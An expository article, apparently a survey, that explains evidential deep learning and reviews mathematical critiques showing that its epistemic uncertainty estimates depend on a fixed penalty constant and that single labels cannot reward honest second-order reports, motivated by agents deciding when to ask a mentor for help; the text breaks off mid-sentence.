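# Critiques of evidential deep learning and of splitting uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts

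## Two kinds of uncertainty and the networks that claim to separate them

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods that train a neural network to output, with each prediction, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is and where the uncertainty comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) comes from noise in the world, such as a blurred photograph or a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the network's lack of knowledge. Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups published evidential networks and presented them as a way to measure each kind separately with little computation. Since 2022, other papers, many of them mathematical, have disputed that the epistemic measure reflects what the network hasn't learned.

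The dispute matters most when someone wants to act on an uncertainty estimate, for example to decide when an agent should ask for help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that at every timestep either picks an action itself or defers to a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. They prove that the agent's performance eventually reaches at least the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent is an idealisation because the computation it requires is intractable, so anyone who builds a real one needs a signal for when to ask that takes less computation.

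An agent cannot ask its mentor about everything, because the mentor's time is scarce, and it cannot learn by trying everything when some mistakes are irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an algorithm either queries the mentor constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. It also shows that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online sense, the rate of queries and the agent's shortfall in performance can both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar guarantee for environments with irreversible dynamics and infinitely many states, provided that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar states.

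So the agent should spend its questions where an answer buys something. Suppose a driving agent sees a shape on the road at dusk and gives even odds to a plastic bag and a rock. If the doubt comes from a grainy image, a mentor who looks at the same image can do little better, and the answer will not help with the next grainy image. If the doubt comes from never having met such an object, the mentor probably recognises it, and after a few answers the agent need not ask again. This is the main reason for wanting to tell noise from ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list calling in a human among the uses of an epistemic number. Engineers already build such systems: *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving agent that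 requests expert advice according to its uncertainty, with one measure for how far the parts of an ensemble disagree and another for the spread of the returns they predict. (Whether ignorance alone is the right trigger is a further question, since a noisy gamble with high stakes may deserve a question too.)

### What the terms mean

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain for someone who knew the true outcome probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and more data could remove it. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome from all sources.

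Deep learning's usual version of the distinction comes from Kendall and Gal (2017), *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*. They open with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted driving system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and suggest that a high uncertainty on that prediction might have led to a better decision. They illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a network that estimates distance from a single picture. A featureless wall gives the network almost no information about distance, and more pictures of featureless walls will not change that. They also point out that a network that models only the noise cannot identify inputs unlike anything in its training data, whereas a measure of epistemic uncertainty can. Much of the later work depends on this claim.

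The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Aleatoric uncertainty can be called irreducible only if the input is fixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets a doubtful answer from an unreliable software service. To the agent this is noise, but it can reduce some of it by sending the query again or checking the answer against another source. Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty measures. According to *Position* (2025), which calls for reassessing the whole dichotomy, some definitions track how much the candidate models disagree and others track how many candidates are left, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case.

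### A coin of unknown bias

A coin is enough to make all this exact. Write θ for the probability of heads. Someone who knows θ still faces uncertainty about the next flip, and the standard measure of it is Shannon's entropy, here in bits:

H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂ (1 − θ)

The entropy of a coin toss is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0 for a coin with two heads. This uncertainty is purely aleatoric.

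Someone who does not know θ can spread their belief over its possible values. The result is a second-order distribution: a probability distribution over outcome distributions. (Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, call it a meta distribution.) For a coin the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density at θ is proportional to

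θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

and whose mean is a/(a + b). Its parameters behave like counts. Beta(1,1) is flat, with every bias equally likely, and it is the usual way to represent having seen no flips at all. Each head then adds one to a and each tail adds one to b. After 99 heads and 99 tails the belief is Beta(100,100), a narrow peak around 0.5.

With more than two outcomes the Dirichlet distribution does the same work. For K classes with probabilities p₁ to p_K it has K positive parameters, α₁ to α_K, and a density proportional to

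p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × … × p_K^(α_K−1)

The mean probability of class k is α_k/α₀, where α₀, the pseudo-count, is the sum of all the parameters. For a given mean, a larger α₀ concentrates the belief more tightly around it, so people read α₀ as the amount of evidence behind a prediction.

This reading is literally correct for the coin, where the pseudo-count is the number of flips plus two. It is harder to justify for a neural network that classifies photographs, because each photograph is usually new to the network and nobody has a tally of the labels it received. The network's pseudo-count has to stand in for this missing count, and most of the arguments about evidential networks are about whether training can make it do so.

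To turn a second-order distribution into separate amounts of noise and ignorance, most papers use an identity from information theory. With Y for the outcome and Θ for the unknown probabilities,

H(Y) = H(Y|Θ) + I(Y;Θ)

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction and measures total uncertainty. H(Y|Θ) is the average entropy of the candidate predictions, weighted by how plausible each candidate is. It measures aleatoric uncertainty, because fixing a candidate removes uncertainty about which candidate is correct and leaves only the noise. The remainder, the mutual information I(Y;Θ), is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. It is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from learning the true probabilities.

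Every Beta(n, n) belief has mean 0.5, so the total is always 1 bit. The average entropy is 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(2n) in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to bits. For n = 1 the sum is 1/2, or 0.72 bits. For n = 100 the terms run from 1/101 to 1/200 and add up to 0.691, or 0.996 bits.

| Belief about the coin | Flips behind it | Standard deviation of θ | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
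|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | none | 0.29 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Beta(10,10) | 9 heads, 9 tails | 0.11 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.035 |
| Beta(100,100) | 99 heads, 99 tails | 0.035 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

A rule based only on total uncertainty would treat the first and last rows alike. But in the first case, an agent betting on the next flip might well benefit from a mentor who has watched the coin for a while. In the last case, the agent already knows nearly everything there is to know about the coin, and the mentor cannot predict the flip either.

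A mutual information of 0.28 looks small for a belief that is supposed to represent complete ignorance. This is because entropy changes little near a bias of 0.5. A coin with a bias of 0.4 or 0.6 is almost as unpredictable as a fair one, so learning the exact bias would on average leave most of the uncertainty in place. Critics count this against mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

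### Many models, or one model with more outputs

An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax function, which outputs one probability per class. These probabilities give only the mean of a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the class probabilities themselves. Beta(1,1) and Beta(100,100) both have a mean of 0.5, for example, though the second is much narrower. Older methods use many models to estimate the spread.

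A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights and updates it on the training data to a posterior, which covers the weight settings that are still plausible. Each setting gives its own prediction for a given input, and together these predictions form the second-order distribution. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of realistic size, so practitioners approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, the approximation that Kendall and Gal use, runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a random part of the network at each pass, to see how the outputs vary. An even cruder approximation is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and treat their predictions as samples.

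The entropy identity also applies to networks. Suppose that, given the same input, one network assigns "rock" a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both networks had assigned 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be aleatoric.

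The obvious drawback is that five networks take five times the computation to train and to run. Wimmer and colleagues note that ensembles therefore seldom have more than five to ten members, and so few samples cover the space of possible predictions badly, which hurts the epistemic estimate in particular. There is also no guarantee that the members will disagree where they should. Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that the members should agree near the training data and scatter far away from it, but that it is hard to choose a prior over millions of weights that makes this happen.

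An evidential network does not use sampling. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a two-class problem. An ordinary network outputs the probability θ, while the evidential version outputs the parameters a and b of a Beta distribution over θ. Closed-form formulas then give the prediction, the aleatoric part and the epistemic part from one pass through one network.

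The weights are now fixed, though, so the spread no longer comes from disagreement between models. It has to come from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. As Malinin and Gales observe, multiplying all the Dirichlet parameters by the same factor leaves the mean unchanged, and the usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the mean, so it is the same for Beta(2,2) and Beta(200,200). Training therefore needs something else to determine the pseudo-count, and much of the difference between the method families is in what they use.

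### The method families

The name comes from Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. They start from a theory of evidence in which one can assign belief to "any of these" as well as to particular answers. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and each class's Dirichlet parameter is its evidence plus one. The uncertainty is u = K/S, where K is the number of classes and S is the pseudo-count. With ten classes and no evidence, S is 10 and u is 1. With 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the rest, S is 50 and u is 0.2. For the coins above, u is 1 for the unflipped coin and 0.01 for the much-flipped one. A penalty in the loss limits the evidence by pulling evidence for the wrong classes toward zero.

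In their main demonstration, they rotated a handwritten digit 1 step by step. The ordinary network classified it as a 2 at some angles and a 5 at others, with high probability each time, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose once the rotation passed about 50 degrees. They also tested networks trained only on digits with letters, and networks trained on five kinds of object with photographs of five other kinds. They found their network more uncertain on these inputs than dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks.

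Malinin and Gales took a more direct approach in the same year with the prior network. They train it to output a sharp Dirichlet at the correct class on ordinary data, and a flat one on a supplied set of out-of-distribution (OOD) examples from a different source. The Dirichlet should peak in a corner for a clear input, peak in the centre for a noisy one, and be flat for an unfamiliar one. They call the uncertainty in the flat case *distributional* and distinguish it from uncertainty about the weights, while Shen and colleagues class it as a kind of epistemic uncertainty.

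*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) shows that the original loss for prior networks forces the pseudo-count down where classes overlap. This makes noise look like ignorance, though the networks were designed to separate the two. The loss measures the mismatch between two distributions with a formula that is not symmetric, and swapping the two arguments fixes the problem on the paper's synthetic data. The swap also cut the error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 14.7 to 7.5 percent. The designer still sets the target pseudo-count for ordinary data by hand. Malinin and Gales add that one would ideally train on known second-order distributions, but that in practice each input comes with only a class label.

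Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, considered it hopeless to rely on supplied OOD examples, because no finite set can represent everything outside the training distribution. Their network maps each input to a point in a small internal space and estimates, for each class, the density of its training examples at that point. The pseudo-count for a class is that density times the number of training examples in the class, and adding one gives the Dirichlet parameter. Because a density must integrate to one, each class has a fixed total of evidence, so placing much of it near the training data leaves little for anywhere else. If the network is trained on handwritten digits, a shape halfway between a 0 and a 6 should get plenty of evidence, split between the two classes, while a picture of a shoe should get almost none.

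In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) extended the idea from classes to continuous quantities such as distance. They model the outcome as a bell curve with unknown mean and variance, and the network outputs the four parameters (γ, ν, α, β) of a distribution over both. The prediction is γ. The aleatoric part is the expected variance, β/(α − 1), and the epistemic part is the variance of the unknown mean, β/(ν(α − 1)). The second is the first divided by ν, which they interpret as a number of "virtual observations" of the mean. If the noise variance is 4 and ν is 10, the epistemic variance is 0.4. The separation therefore depends on the network estimating ν correctly.

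### What the networks were said to offer

Shen and colleagues sort the claims made for evidential networks into three groups: that they are fast, that they do well on tasks such as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and that they can tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

Evidential networks are fast because of their design. On nine standard regression datasets, Amini and colleagues measured about 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with 3 to 4 milliseconds for five dropout passes or an ensemble of five networks, even when the five ran in parallel.

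The detection results were strong as well. A common score is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary one; guessing gives 50 percent. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and photographs of house numbers as the OOD data, the prior network of Malinin and Gales scored 98.5 percent and Monte Carlo dropout scored 90.6. Charpentier and colleagues used a related score, the area under the precision-recall curve. On a table of sensor readings with two classes held back as OOD, their posterior network, trained without any OOD data, scored 88.7 and the ensemble scored 50.6.

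These results provide limited evidence on the third claim. To compare methods on equal terms, Sensoy and colleagues scored every network by the entropy of its averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty, so their comparison did not test the split. Malinin and Gales compared several measures and found little difference between them on clean images, which contain hardly any noise that could be confused with ignorance. When they added heavy noise to the digits, the choice of measure mattered a great deal. A measure of how flat the Dirichlet is still separated digits from unfamiliar characters almost perfectly, at 99.8. Mutual information from the same network dropped to 22.3, well below guessing, which means that it usually ranked the familiar digits as stranger than the unfamiliar characters.

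Ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty is also different from measuring it. Jürgens and colleagues point out that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and similar benchmark tasks need only relative values, with the less familiar input getting the higher number. An agent that weighs the burden of asking a question against the harm of a mistake needs a number whose size is meaningful and that falls as the agent learns. Otherwise it will keep asking at the same rate however much it learns.

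According to the theoretical work, evidential networks do not provide such a number. Shen and colleagues prove that a wide class of the training objectives pulls the second-order distribution toward a target that does not depend on the amount of training data. This is like having to be as unsure of a coin's bias after 198 flips as after two. For the regression version, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) finds that the epistemic output reflects how quickly training converges at each point, so only its relative changes are informative. Yet the same networks often do well on benchmarks for uncertainty estimates, sometimes better than ensembles that need several times as much compute to run. Shen and colleagues conclude that the networks do well despite their poor uncertainty estimates, but this does not explain what the networks are detecting when they succeed.

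## Proofs of what evidential classifiers learn at their optimum

An evidential network learns its pseudo-count from its training loss, so one way to find out what the pseudo-count means is to work out which value minimizes the loss. For most evidential classifiers, this value can be derived exactly and depends on a constant that the designer picks before training.

### The losses

Take one input with one observed label y. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₁ to α_K. Write S for the pseudo-count and p̂_k = α_k/S for the mean probability of class k. Training has to score this whole distribution of candidate predictions against a single label. With an *inner* expectation, one averages the candidates first and then scores the average. With an *outer* expectation, one scores every candidate separately and then averages the scores. (The names come from Jürgens and colleagues.)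 Sensoy and colleagues wrote out three losses of this sort:

- inner log loss: log S − log α_y
- outer log loss: ψ(S) − ψ(α_y)
- outer squared loss: Σ_k (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ_k p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)/(S + 1)

Here y_k is 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The order of averaging matters. Suppose a coin has just landed heads, and compare the flat belief Beta(1,1) with the narrow belief Beta(100,100). The inner log loss is 0.693 for both because, like ordinary cross-entropy, it depends only on the mean. The outer log loss is 1 for the flat belief and 0.696 for the narrow one, and the outer squared loss is 0.667 for the flat belief and 0.502 for the narrow one. Both outer losses are therefore lower for the narrow belief, even though a single flip doesn't justify it.

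To stop the narrowing, designers add a penalty that pulls the output back toward the flat Dirichlet:

loss + λ × KL( Dir(α₁, …, α_K) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared loss because they found that both log losses produced excessive evidence and less stable results. Posterior networks use the outer log loss with a term that favors high entropy in the Dirichlet. This term is equivalent to the KL penalty because the divergence from a flat distribution is minus the entropy plus a constant.

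### Two requirements for an honest loss

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*, asked whether minimising these losses trains a network to accurately represent its epistemic uncertainty. They simplified the problem to predicting coin flips, which is equivalent to classification with the same input every time, and set two requirements for the belief about the coin's bias that minimises the loss. First, its expected uncertainty must never rise as the number of flips grows, and must fall at some point. Second, with unlimited flips, the belief must shrink to a single point at the true bias.

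Without a penalty, the outer losses fail because their minimiser is a point mass, which amounts to a claim of complete certainty about the coin's bias, whether the learner has seen two flips or two thousand. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex score such as −log p is never lower than the score at the average p. For example, after a head, a belief split equally between biases of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average log loss of 1.20, while a point mass at their mean, 0.5, has a loss of 0.69. A learner can therefore always replace its belief with a point mass at the mean without increasing its loss.

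Bengs and colleagues argued that with a penalty, the learner fails one requirement or the other, because the belief still collapses to a point if λ is too small and never shrinks to one if λ is too large. Part of this argument contains an error, discussed below, but their explanation of what goes wrong has held up better. In ordinary Bayesian inference, there is one prior for the whole dataset, and its influence fades as the data accumulate. An evidential loss adds the penalty to every training example, so the balance between data and prior doesn't change as the dataset grows. The loss also doesn't depend on how many examples the learner has seen. A nearly flat belief is reasonable after three flips and unreasonable after three thousand, but the loss for a given label is the same in both cases.

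### The fixed target

Shen and colleagues then derived the optimum exactly, and for the log loss the proof is short. Fix an input and let η_k be the true probability of class k. Write q for the density of the network's Dirichlet and u for the flat density. Averaged over the labels that this input could receive, the outer log loss plus the penalty is

E_q[ −Σ_k η_k log p_k ] + λ E_q[ log q(p) − log u(p) ]

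Taking λ outside and collecting the logarithms gives

λ E_q[ log q(p) − log( u(p) × p₁^(η₁/λ) × … × p_K^(η_K/λ) ) ]

Since u is constant, the product inside the last logarithm has the shape of a Dirichlet density with parameters 1 + η_k/λ; only the normalising constant is missing. The whole expression is therefore λ times the KL divergence from q to that Dirichlet, plus a number that the network cannot influence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions coincide, so at the optimum

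α_k = 1 + η_k/λ and S = K + 1/λ

(A designer who prefers some other prior Dirichlet puts its parameters in place of the ones.)

This is the belief Bayes' rule would give someone who had seen exactly 1/λ labels for this input, in the true proportions. The formula does not depend on the number of labels in the training set. Shen and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 by default, so the optimum for their networks corresponds to having seen ten thousand labels for every input.

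The result covers several methods because their losses, though motivated differently, are equivalent. Shen and colleagues prove that the reverse-KL loss for prior networks, the loss for posterior networks and a loss from variational inference (which approximates a Bayesian posterior by optimisation) all have this minimiser. In prior networks, 1/λ is the sharpness that the designer sets by hand for ordinary data, typically 100 or 1,000. With the squared loss and the penalty above, the target is no longer a Dirichlet, but it is still fixed. For a coin, it is a bell curve around the true bias, cut off at 0 and 1, with a width that depends only on λ. The theorem does not cover one variant, which weights the squared loss by the Fisher information of the Dirichlet. The leftover constant in the proof then depends on the network's weights, so the last step fails.

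Researchers who favour evidential networks have since found the same structure. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, derive the loss from a generalised Bayes' rule in which each label counts 1/λ times. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, prove that standard training approximates a Bayesian model with reweighted labels, and conclude that this training mixes up epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

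### A worked example

An input with true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a true aleatoric uncertainty of 0.469 bits. The table gives the network's optimum for this input at three values of λ.

| λ | Belief at the optimum | Labels it corresponds to | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Beta(10,2) | 10 | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.055 |
| 0.01 | Beta(91,11) | 100 | 0.493 | 0.486 | 0.007 |
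| 0.0001 | Beta(9001,1001) | 10,000 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.00007 |

Liu and colleagues derive an approximation that can be used to check the epistemic column. For large pseudo-counts, the mutual information is about (K − 1)/(2S) nats, which is 0.0049 nats, or 0.007 bits, when S = 102.

Changing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the epistemic estimate to about an eighth of its value, though the network has learned nothing more. The aleatoric estimate also falls, from 0.60 to 0.49 bits, although by definition it describes the input and should not depend on a training setting. An agent that asks its mentor whenever the mutual information exceeds 0.03 bits will always ask about this input with λ = 0.1 and never with λ = 0.01, regardless of how many examples it trained on.

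At the optimum, every input within the training distribution has the same pseudo-count, so the measure u = K/S is identical for a kind of input that makes up half the training set and for one that appears twice. Mutual information varies slightly. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.051 bits for an input whose label is certain, 0.055 for the one in the table and 0.058 for one whose label is a fair coin flip. But this variation follows the noise in the labels, which an epistemic measure is supposed to leave out.

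Liu and colleagues accept that the number does not go to zero with unlimited data. They say it measures *distributional* uncertainty, and that a single trained network leaves out the separate uncertainty about its weights. This fairly describes what the network computes. They also thereby concede that the number excludes the uncertainty that more data would shrink, which is the point that matters for deference.

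### The error in the 2022 proofs

Shen and colleagues also found a mistake in Bengs and colleagues' proofs for the penalised loss. Both proofs set the entropy of a point mass to 0, which is correct for a quantity with finitely many values, but the bias of a coin is continuous. A uniform belief over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is −2.3 for a width of 0.1 and −6.9 for a width of 0.001, and falls without limit as the interval shrinks. The penalty on a point mass is therefore infinite for any positive λ, so the belief cannot collapse to one.

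The claim about small λ is therefore wrong. The claim about large λ is correct and can be strengthened, since by the fixed-target theorem the belief does not shrink to a point for any positive λ. The result for the loss without a penalty still holds.

The other requirement, that uncertainty should not rise with more data, also fails. For a coin, the observed frequency of heads replaces η in the formula. Suppose the coin is fair and λ is 0.1. After one flip that lands heads, the optimum is Beta(11,1), with a standard deviation of 0.08. (A tail gives the mirror image.) After a million flips, the optimum is very nearly Beta(6,6), with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the network's uncertainty about the coin's bias is higher than it was after one flip.

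A simulation in the 2022 paper seems to contradict all this. For a fair coin and λ = 1, Bengs and colleagues report that the entropy of the fitted belief, measured over a thousand bins, fell from 9.6 bits after ten flips to 3.2 bits after 100,000, whereas a belief with a fixed target should barely change. They probably applied the penalty once to the whole sample instead of once per flip. For the larger values of λ, their entropies depend almost entirely on the ratio of flips to λ. For example, 100 flips with λ = 0.1 and 10,000 flips with λ = 10 both give 6.530 bits. Applying the penalty once produces this pattern, and ordinary Bayesian inference also applies the prior once. So the simulation probably shows a belief that narrows as data accumulate, which evidential losses do not produce.

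One possible repair is to let λ shrink as the data grow. With λ = 1/N for N flips, the optimum becomes Beta(1 + heads, 1 + tails), the correct Bayesian answer. Bengs and colleagues objected that someone outside the learner would then control its uncertainty. That hardly seems a serious problem for a coin. A more serious one arises with many different inputs, because N is one number for the whole dataset. If forty photographs in a million show a snowplough, λ = 1/N gives each snowplough a million labels' worth of evidence. The relevant number is closer to forty, but nothing in the loss trains the network to use it.

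### Comparison with retraining

Jürgens and colleagues ask what a correct report of epistemic uncertainty would look like. Their answer is the reference distribution, which is the distribution of predictions obtained by repeatedly drawing a fresh dataset of the same size, retraining an ordinary network on it, and recording the network's prediction for the input. The spread of these predictions shows how much the prediction depends on which sample was drawn. An evidential network should output something close to that spread, and they prove three results about whether it does.

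Theorem 3.2 concerns the inner loss without a penalty. Since this loss sees only the mean of a Dirichlet, any pseudo-count is optimal, and the one that a network ends up with depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. If one adds a penalty, the data still determine little beyond the mean, and the penalty picks the spread. (The same loss causes related trouble in deep evidential regression, where the network has four parameters to fit.)

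Theorem 3.3 extends the collapse result from coins to networks, and from class labels to continuous outcomes and counts. If the network is flexible enough to output any second-order distribution at any input, a point mass at every training input minimises the outer loss when that loss has no penalty term. The reference distribution, however, is never a point mass when the dataset is finite, because retraining on new data changes the prediction at least a little.

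For the penalised losses, Jürgens and colleagues use the standard result that minimising a loss plus λ times a penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone while keeping the penalty below some limit. The penalty sums how far the outputs are from flat over all training inputs. Choosing λ therefore fixes an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set, and training only distributes it among the inputs. The right budget would depend on the amount of data and the difficulty of the problem, but λ is chosen without reference to either. They conclude in Theorem 3.4 that for any source of data there is some λ and some input for which the network's output differs from the reference distribution.

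As stated, Theorem 3.4 shows only that some λ gives a wrong answer, so a defender could still hope to find a good λ by tuning. Shen and colleagues mostly rule this out, because their formula gives the output for every λ. One could tune λ so that the spread roughly matches the reference at one input and one sample size. But the reference spread is wider where data are scarce and narrows as they accumulate, while the spread at the optimum does not depend on the amount of data.

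One could also reject the standard used to judge epistemic uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues call it a pragmatic choice and do not regard it as the true epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the architecture and the optimiser. A Bayesian would prefer a posterior conditioned on the one dataset actually observed. But the fixed-target result does not depend on this choice, because it requires only that epistemic uncertainty shrink as the data grow, which is part of the definition.

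### What the theorems leave open

These results all apply to a network that has reached the global minimum of its loss, can output any Dirichlet at any input, and has trained on effectively unlimited labels. They also cover only inputs from the training distribution. Real networks violate each of these conditions to some degree.

Limited data can make the problem worse, because a network with unlimited capacity can fit each label separately if every training input is distinct and has one label. With λ = 0.1 and two classes, its optimum for an input with the first label is then Beta(11,1), whatever the true probabilities are. The true probabilities enter the formula only if the network treats similar inputs alike and so averages over their labels. How much it does this depends on its architecture and on when training stops, which the theorems do not cover.

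Training also does not necessarily reach the minimum. When Jürgens and colleagues used the outer loss without a penalty on a small two-class problem, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as expected if the optimum lies at infinity. Training can also stall when the evidence is close to zero. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) analyses this "learning freeze", in which some functions that keep the evidence non-negative leave almost no gradient once they have mapped an example to almost no evidence. The network then assigns high uncertainty to an example that it has seen many times.

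The original evidential network also needs separate treatment, because its penalty differs from the one in the theorems. Sensoy and colleagues remove the true class's evidence before computing the divergence, so the penalty falls only on evidence for the wrong classes. Tang, Jia and colleagues point out in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) that nothing then limits the evidence for the true class. If an input always has the first of two labels and the network assigns no evidence to the second, the squared loss is 0.026 with 10 units of evidence for the first label and 0.0004 with 100 units, and the penalty is zero in both cases. For inputs like this, whose label never varies, the evidence has no finite optimum, so the pseudo-count depends on how long training runs and how large the weights become.

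Some practitioners accept the theorems and use the method anyway. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, grants that its loss does not in theory lead to a belief of the right shape. It treats evidential learning as a heuristic and relies on an entropy penalty and early stopping to prevent a collapse to point predictions. This is defensible, but the spread of the belief then depends on the penalty and the stopping time as well as the data, and one has to check by experiment whether it is useful. In one such check on image classifiers, Shen and colleagues found that the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew.

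The largest gap in these proofs concerns unfamiliar inputs. The loss is an average over training inputs, so it doesn't directly constrain the network's output on other inputs. Prior networks are an exception because they also train on supplied OOD examples. For the other networks, the output on an unfamiliar input is an extrapolation, and the theorems don't determine how flat or sharp it is. Carlotti and colleagues argue that standard evidential networks are systematically overconfident on such inputs. Shen and colleagues compare the networks that do well to energy-based detectors, which separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs but aren't meant to measure ignorance. A network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty could therefore be meaningless on every familiar input and still rise reliably on unfamiliar ones.

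## Proofs that single labels cannot reward honest reports of ignorance

The fixed target is a property of particular losses, so it does not rule out designing a better one. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) shows in a few lines that no loss can train a network to report its ignorance truthfully, in the strict sense of "truthfully", when each input comes with one observed label. Having two or more labels for the same input removes this obstacle, at least partly.

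### Why networks can learn ordinary probabilities

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability q of rain and then pays a penalty that depends on the weather. Under the log score, the penalty is −log q if it rains and −log(1 − q) if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is p expects to pay

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the expected penalty is smallest at q = p. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.611 for announcing 0.7, 0.693 for hedging to 0.5, and 0.765 for exaggerating to 0.9. Some other penalties favor exaggeration. If the penalty is the distance between q and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), the same forecaster's expected penalty is 0.42 for announcing 0.7 but only 0.30 for announcing 1.0.

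A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher expected loss. A proper loss does not necessarily reward honesty, since a loss that is the same for every report is also proper.

Strict propriety explains how a network can learn probabilities that nobody observes. Over many examples, the average log score approaches its expected value under the true probabilities, and only the true probabilities minimise that value. If the network cannot distinguish between some inputs, its best output for all of them is the average of their true probabilities.

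### The same requirement for second-order reports

Bengs and colleagues move the definition up one level. The learner now reports a whole second-order distribution R and incurs a loss L(R, y) when the label is y. If its actual belief is Q, its expected loss is

S(R, Q) = E_{p∼Q} [ Σ_y p(y) L(R, y) ]

They call S a second-order scoring rule. It is proper if S(R, Q) ≥ S(Q, Q) for all Q and R, and strictly proper if equality holds only when R = Q.

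Since L(R, y) does not depend on p, the expectation applies only to p(y). Writing m_Q(y) for the mean probability of label y under Q,

S(R, Q) = Σ_y m_Q(y) L(R, y)

For any fixed report, the expected loss depends on the belief Q only through its mean. Take two different beliefs, Q and Q′, with the same mean. Each report has the same expected loss under both, so S(Q, Q′) = S(Q, Q) and S(Q′, Q′) = S(Q′, Q). A strictly proper rule must give the honest report the lowest expected loss, which requires S(Q, Q) < S(Q′, Q) when the belief is Q and S(Q′, Q′) < S(Q, Q′) when it is Q′. Substituting the two equalities into the second inequality gives S(Q′, Q) < S(Q, Q), which contradicts the first. So no strictly proper second-order scoring rule exists.

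A uniform belief about a coin's bias and certainty that the coin is fair both give heads a mean probability of 0.5. If a report incurs loss a after heads and b after tails, its expected loss is therefore (a + b)/2 under either belief. For example, a point mass at 0.5 minimises the expected outer log loss under both beliefs. Adding the usual penalty can change the best report, but it remains the same for both beliefs.

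One can avoid the contradiction by allowing only one report for each mean, for example by fixing the pseudo-count in advance, but then the pseudo-count carries no information about ignorance. The same problem arises with continuous outcomes. A measurement with known mean 0 and normal noise of variance 2 has the same predictive distribution as one with normal noise of variance 1 and an uncertain mean, if the belief about that mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A score based on a single measurement therefore cannot reward a learner for reporting the correct case.

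### The published theorem and its scope

The theorem in the paper is more complicated than this argument. For classification, it states that no loss L induces a proper second-order scoring rule if either of these conditions holds:

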